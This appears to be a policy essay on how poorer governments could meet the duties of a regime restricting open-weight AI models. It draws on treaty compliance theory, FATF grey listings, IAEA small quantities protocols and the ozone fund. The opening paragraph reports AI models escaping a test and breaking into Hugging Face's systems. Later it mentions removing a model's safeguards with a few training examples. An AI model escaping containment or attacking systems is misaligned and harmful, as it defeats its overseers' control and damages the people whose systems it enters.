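A ministry that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would have carried on working. Uren describes a company that had good reason to want this independence. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

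Joining a release regime could make a government easier to pressure later. If its agencies gave up covered models, they would probably rely more on closed ones, and access to those could be cut off. A government could reasonably ask for guaranteed notice of any cut-off before it agreed to join.

### Help or penalties

How well this pressure works depends on why states break agreements. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They usually fail because of ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled people, or the time it takes to change a society or an economy. Sanctions are costly and don't address these causes. Chayes and Chayes preferred reporting, technical help, persuasion and better ways of settling what a treaty means.

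Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states usually comply, but largely because most treaties require little that the parties would not have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it made states act very differently than they otherwise would. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalty needed to deter it.

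Suppose a small state could earn $2 million a year by licensing a hub that hosts covered models, and the other parties had a 50 per cent chance of finding out. A penalty would deter the state only if it exceeded $4 million, because the state would expect to pay it only half the time. Another state might intend to comply but have nobody who can recognise a covered model when its file has been renamed. Doubling the penalty would double that state's expected loss but would not help its officials identify the files.

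The same country can be in both positions, because some duties are much deeper than others. A law against releasing untested frontier models would barely affect the hypothetical country, since nobody there makes them. Blocking Hugging Face would hurt its students, start-ups and researchers, so its officials would be tempted to let the block lapse. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument implies that this duty would need the strongest penalties, but it is also the duty the government would have the best grounds to object to.

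FATF's experience partly supports both views. Haiti has completed its national risk assessment, and FATF acknowledges its political commitment amid severe social, economic and security problems. But all of Haiti's deadlines have expired, and after five years on the list it still lacks a working system for supervising high-risk businesses, so more pressure is unlikely to help.

Iran and North Korea are on FATF's "black list" and face the heaviest measures. FATF asks governments to end relations with North Korean banks and close their branches, and urges restrictions on Iranian banks. But FIN-FSA reports that Iran has failed to address most of its action plan since 2016, and that North Korea has become more connected to the international financial system. Penalties have not changed the behaviour of these two governments, though fear of similar treatment may have kept others cooperative.

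Most of the countries that reformed received help as well as a threat, because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) offers support for a year before it publicly names a country. A regime limiting the release of open-weight models should follow the same sequence and reserve penalties for governments that refuse help or make money from weak enforcement. However, a government that does not want to enforce a rule can always claim that it is unable to.

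### What a government can do when named

A government can do the most to improve its position before it is listed. Kuwait, which joined FATF's grey list in February 2026, has three items in its action plan, while Papua New Guinea, listed the same month, has seven. Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina have nine each. Kuwait is richer than the other three, but FATF also credits it with making significant progress before the listing on the vast majority of the recommendations from its evaluation.

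Suppose inspectors in the hypothetical country find a covered model on a commercial server and learn that 12 of the 60 internet providers have not blocked a listed site. The authority should be able to show them the dated orders it sent to all 60 providers, its own tests of whether they complied, and its notes on every file it has examined. Thirty examined files, most of them harmless, would be more convincing than a year of declarations that report nothing. Copies of its requests for help would also matter, especially the unanswered ones.

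The next step is a plan with dates. Missing an optimistic date can be worse than asking for more time at the start. All of Vietnam's deadlines expired in May 2025, and in October 2026 FATF warned that it would consider further steps if Vietnam made no tangible improvement by the next meeting, according to FIN-FSA. The plan should also give the cause of each failure, since inability and refusal need different remedies.

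| Shortfall | Cause | What the government proposes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university's third server is missing from the register | Mistake: nobody checked the import record | Register the server and recheck five years of imports | 1 month |
| Twelve providers have not blocked a listed site | Weak powers: their licences carry no penalty | Add a licence condition, then test all 60 | 3 months |
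| A commercial host runs a renamed covered model | Inability: the authority has no trained examiner | Borrow an examiner from another party and check the host's other servers | 6 months after the examiner arrives |
| Hugging Face remains open | Refusal: a block would harm local developers | Ask the hub to remove listed models and report each reply | Every quarter |

The third deadline starts when the help arrives, so the government is not blamed for another party's delay. The fourth row is a refusal, and the government should say so. If it said it left Hugging Face open because it lacked equipment, another party might offer the equipment, and the government would lose its excuse. An open refusal can at least start a negotiation over whether Hugging Face's own removals are good enough.

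A listed government should also keep reporting even when it may defer. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea deferred their reports in June 2026, so FATF republished its February statements on them, and any bank that consulted the list saw four-month-old information. The plan should also allow a remote check, using photographs, meter readings and video calls, in case the experts cannot travel. Without that, a country could complete every item and stay on the list for years, as Syria and Yemen have.

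## Exemptions, shared services and outside funding

A government can bargain over its duties more easily before it signs an agreement than after other parties have named it for failing to meet them. Its negotiators can refuse a duty, postpone it, share it with other countries or ask someone else to pay for it.

| Duty | Position to take | Offer in return |
|---|---|---|
| Network block on a general model hub | Refuse | Ask the hub to remove listed models |
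| Inspectors permanently on site | Refuse unless other parties pay | Cameras and unannounced visits |
| Registering small clusters | Seek an exemption | One list of chips, kept up to date |
| Registering large sites | Postpone for a year | Name a contact person at once |
| Examining suspect files | Share | Send every suspect file to a joint laboratory |
| Legal and reporting staff | Ask for funding | Publish how the money was spent |

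### The nuclear exemption

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A state with very little material can add a small quantities protocol to its inspection agreement, which suspends many of the state's duties under that agreement. The limits on what the whole country may hold include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium, and none of the material may be in a facility such as a reactor.

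The first version, written in 1974, suspended most reporting and all inspections. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the suspended reporting included the initial report of what nuclear material a state had, so the IAEA could not check whether the state qualified. According to the magazine Arms Control Today, a state that planned a reactor had to give only six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material.

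In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the protocol was too easy to get and suspended too many safeguards requirements. The board kept the exemption but restored the initial report and the right to inspect. States must now also tell the IAEA when they decide to build a nuclear facility, and the exemption then ends.

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had a protocol in force, 76 by the IAEA's count, so each had to agree to it by exchanging letters. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 86 states had the revised protocol in June 2025 and 13 still had the original. Together they make up about half of the 191 states with inspection agreements. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power stations, gave up its original protocol only in the year to June 2025. The IAEA now refuses to draw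 any conclusion about whether the 13 remaining states are keeping their commitments.

### An exemption for states with few chips

A release regime could copy the revised nuclear protocol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this, since it plans verification only for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months and aims to leave smaller activity alone.

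Suppose a state qualified if all the AI chips on its territory, whoever owned them, totalled no more than 100 H100-equivalents and eight terabytes of memory. At the working speed used earlier, 100 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans new models. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in three days, so controlling runs of that size would require a much lower hardware limit.

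| Duty | Nuclear protocol of 1974 | Nuclear protocol since 2005 | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Suspended | Required | List of sites, owners and chips |
| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed | Allowed, but none as routine |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before material arrives | On the decision to build | Before approving a site or import that would exceed the limit |
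| Orders to remove covered models | – | – | Still required |

The last duty has to stay because 100 chips could run four separate services based on Kimi K3.

The hypothetical country has 1,056 chips and would not qualify for the exemption. Without the foreign-owned data centre it would have 56, so one company's investment would disqualify the whole country. A better rule would let a state name its large sites, accept full duties there and exempt everything else.

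The limit should be a fixed number of chips per country, not per person. If a limit of 100 chips for 30 million people were scaled by population, India would be allowed about 4,700. The exemption should also expire after five years unless the parties renew it, since the nuclear board has spent two decades persuading states to give up a generous exemption.

An exemption like this would miss a developer who rented 100 chips in each of ten exempt countries, for a total of 1,000, though slow connections between them would hamper training. Baker and colleagues treat large scattered collections of chips as a separate problem that inspecting known data centres does not solve. Chip suppliers and cloud companies could report large customers to the international body, which could add up each customer's chips across borders, something no exempt state could do alone.

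It would also miss personal computers. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes more than thirty laptops, due in autumn 2026, that can run models of about 120 billion parameters in up to 128 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit would have to exclude such machines, because 63 of them together would exceed it. A chip limit would also fail to catch someone removing a model's safeguards, which took ten training examples and cost less than $0.20 in an experiment that Gomes cites. But routine inspections of data centres would miss both laptops and ten-example fine-tuning anyway, so the exemption makes little difference in these cases.

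The weak-link objection is strongest for copies of weights, which is another reason to keep removal orders in force everywhere.

### More time

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten more years to comply. To qualify, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. Green Cooling Initiative's *Ozone Protection Fund* (2024) still lists this threshold. Rich countries stopped making and importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

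The Kigali Amendment of 2016 did the same for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators but warm the climate. Most developing countries have until 2029 to cut HFC use by 10 per cent, according to TEAP (2026), the protocol's expert panel on technology and costs. Ten others, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, have until 2032. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that use in developing countries began to fall in 2023.

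Ten years would be far too long for AI. Waiting meant a country could buy cheaper refrigerators after factories elsewhere had worked out how to make them, but a country that waited to police model weights would find more copies in circulation and less computing needed to train equivalent models. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of 59,000 over ten years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take the university's 16 chips about 45 minutes. Progress may well slow before then, but even three years at that pace would mean a 27-fold fall.

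Negotiators should therefore ask for short delays and tie them to events where they can. The duty to examine suspect files could begin six months after a laboratory opens to the country's officials, and the duty to register chips a year after the international body publishes its conversion table. A government can name a contact person immediately, but even this step is often delayed. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia found that at the end of 2021 a quarter of the states with small quantities protocols had not named one.

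### The ozone fund

Developing countries also get money through the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which dates from 1991. The fund pays their extra costs of complying, including new factory equipment, training for technicians and customs officers, and help with drafting laws. It also pays for national ozone units, the small government offices that run the programme in each country.

By 2025 donors had pledged a total of $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had paid out $3.9 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved projects in 144 countries. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and four other groups of chemicals, and expect to phase out a sixth group by 2030. Cheaper substitutes and the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined also contributed to the phase-outs.

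The smallest users get little of this money. Multilateral Fund (2025), the fund's report to the 2025 meeting of the parties, shows that Africa has had 27 per cent of the projects but 10 per cent of the funds, while Asia and the Pacific have had 61 per cent. More of the money goes to countries with factories. For the first 10 per cent cut in HFCs, a country that uses under 15 tonnes a year to service equipment can get $135,000, and one that uses 300 to 360 tonnes can get $360,000. The smaller sum would fund the hypothetical country's five-person AI authority for less than 11 months.

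More fundamentally, the fund is an imperfect model for AI because it mostly pays to replace known chemicals, and a factory that has switched to a new refrigerant rarely switches back. Policing copies of AI models has no such end point, because developers keep releasing models and anyone can make another copy of an old one. The fund can also price its work by weight, for example paying up to $5.10 for each kilogram of HFCs in servicing. An AI fund would have no equivalent unit. It could pay for filled posts and examined files, but neither would prove that fewer people were using covered models.

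The fund's payments for national ozone units are a closer precedent, since it still renews them more than three decades after it began. In 2025 it gave emergency money to a unit whose building had burned down. TEAP estimated that this support and other standard activities would require $129 million for 2027 to 2029, less than a tenth of most of its estimates of the total funding needed.

An AI version would be cheap by comparison. If 100 countries each had an authority costing $150,000 a year, the total would be $15 million a year. A 0.1 per cent levy on AI chips priced at about $31,000 each would raise that amount from fewer than half a million chips.

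Donors may still pay less than the work requires. By November 2026, the ozone fund was estimated to need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments negotiating in Kigali settled on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The ozone fund is one of the most successful environmental funds ever, and governments should not expect donors to treat an AI fund better. A poor country should ask for a clause that suspends a funded duty whenever the funding stops.

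A developing-country government should also ask for a say in how outside funding is spent. In 2025 the ozone fund's executive committee had seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and its vice-chair came from Lesotho. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China would initially make the decisions alone.

### Sharing inspectors, examiners and lists

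Small countries already share some treaty work. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has approved a single HFC plan for a group of 12 countries, which saves each of them from preparing its own. It says it also set aside $9.25 million in 2026 for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring to detect unreported emissions. Regional monitoring works for chemicals because they drift across borders. Servers emit nothing comparable, so an AI inspectorate would need people who can enter buildings and open files.

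The best model for a regional inspectorate is probably ABACC, the nuclear agency that Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, so each government has a reason to be thorough and neither has to admit officials from a great power. Two neighbours with similar data centres could do the same for AI. But Brazil and Argentina already had large nuclear programmes and trained staff, and two countries without an examiner would gain nothing by exchanging inspectors.

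Governments could share the work of examining files more easily than site visits, because files can be sent to a common laboratory. Each region has a network of cybersecurity teams that could host one: AfricaCERT in Africa, the ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team in Singapore, and CSIRTAmericas, which the Organization of American States runs. Their members already exchange information about malicious software. But the networks mostly coordinate national teams and have no power to enter a data centre, so governments would have to give them staff and a legal mandate. Some governments would also object to the host country. Singapore, for example, has capable engineers but also a large trade in AI chips to protect.

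An international team that visits sites at a government's request would suit countries with only one or two large sites. The IAEA runs such an advisory service for states that want help with their nuclear accounting, and its COMPASS programme helps them build up their authorities. A release regime should keep advice separate from enforcement, because an honest but understaffed government would have good reason not to ask for help if asking could lead to a listing.

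A common list of covered models would require the least new administration. The international body could send each update directly to model hubs, cloud companies and registered data centres. Ferrari calls model catalogues "a natural control point", and Microsoft already tests and compresses the models in its Foundry Local catalogue. Ferrari also suggests that catalogues disclose what each model derives from and who has modified it. If hubs published this information, examiners would have less work to do when tracing a renamed file.

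But Ferrari wants to help Western models compete with Chinese ones, and companies and governments with the same aim would have an interest in what went on the list. A country whose start-ups build on Qwen should insist on published reasons for each entry and a right to challenge it. It would still need to adopt each update in its own law.

### Money and training available now

The World AI Cooperation Organization could be a source of help. Ten of its 29 founding members are African and 12 are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) sets out the organization's aims but gives no budget, and it is unclear what, if anything, the organization has paid for since July.

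China has made the firmest offer so far. At the conference where the organization was launched, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places were divided equally among the 144 countries that the ozone fund has helped, each would get about seven a year. Two would be enough to train the hypothetical country's technical staff. The courses may not cover enforcement, though. Ferrari describes China's capacity-building programmes as a way to promote its open models to governments, and a course on deploying Qwen would not necessarily teach an official how to recognise a disguised copy of it.

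In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. That figure is a target, so a finance ministry cannot count on it in a budget. Until one of these sources publishes accounts, a negotiator should treat them all as promises and ask for funding in the agreement itself.

### The example country with these reliefs

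The hypothetical country's authority started with 684 working days of tasks a year and a realistic minimum of five staff. Suppose its negotiators win an exemption for the four smaller computing sites, a limit of one declaration a year, a regional laboratory and the right to refuse network blocking.

| Task | Days before | Days after | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 60 | 15 | One a year instead of four |
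| Incident notices | 60 | 30 | The laboratory writes the technical part |
| Technical examination of incidents | 240 | 30 | Staff only copy the files and send them |
| Legal orders | 90 | 90 | Nothing |
| Appeals | 90 | 90 | Nothing |
| Checks on internet providers | 60 | 0 | No blocks to check |
| Checks on computing sites' records | 60 | 24 | Quarterly at the foreign-owned site, yearly at the others |
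| Adopting updates to the list | 24 | 24 | Nothing |
| Total | 684 | 303 | |

The total falls from 3.1 posts to 1.4. The laboratory accounts for 240 of the 381 days saved, while the exemption and the yearly declaration together save only 81. A negotiator who could win just one concession should therefore choose the laboratory, even though an exemption sounds more generous.

The two technical posts are no longer needed. Nor is a separate head, because a manager at the telecoms regulator can supervise the two remaining staff. The lawyer still has 204 days of work on orders, appeals and list updates. No outside body can take over this work, because only the state can give orders to a company on its territory. The reporting officer has 99 days of work and can spend the rest of the year accompanying visiting inspectors and covering the lawyer's routine tasks.

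The hypothetical country's own salary bill falls from $150,000 a year to $60,000, but it also has to pay a share of the laboratory's costs. Suppose the laboratory serves ten similar countries, each with 30 incidents a year. If practised examiners need four days for each incident instead of eight, and a yearly visit to each country takes another 15 days of their time, the laboratory needs about seven people. At $60,000 each, their salaries come to $42,000 per country, so the hypothetical country pays $102,000 in all and saves about a third.

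The authority now spends eight days on each incident instead of 16, so it has less incentive to avoid looking for covered models. A fund could reduce that incentive further by paying the authority a small fee for every file it sends to the laboratory, whatever the result, up to a yearly limit.

The arrangement also makes the country dependent on the laboratory. If the laboratory lost its funding and closed, the country's office would have to take back 240 days of work with nobody trained to do it. In that case, the agreement should suspend the duty to examine files until the laboratory reopens or the country has had time to hire its own examiners.
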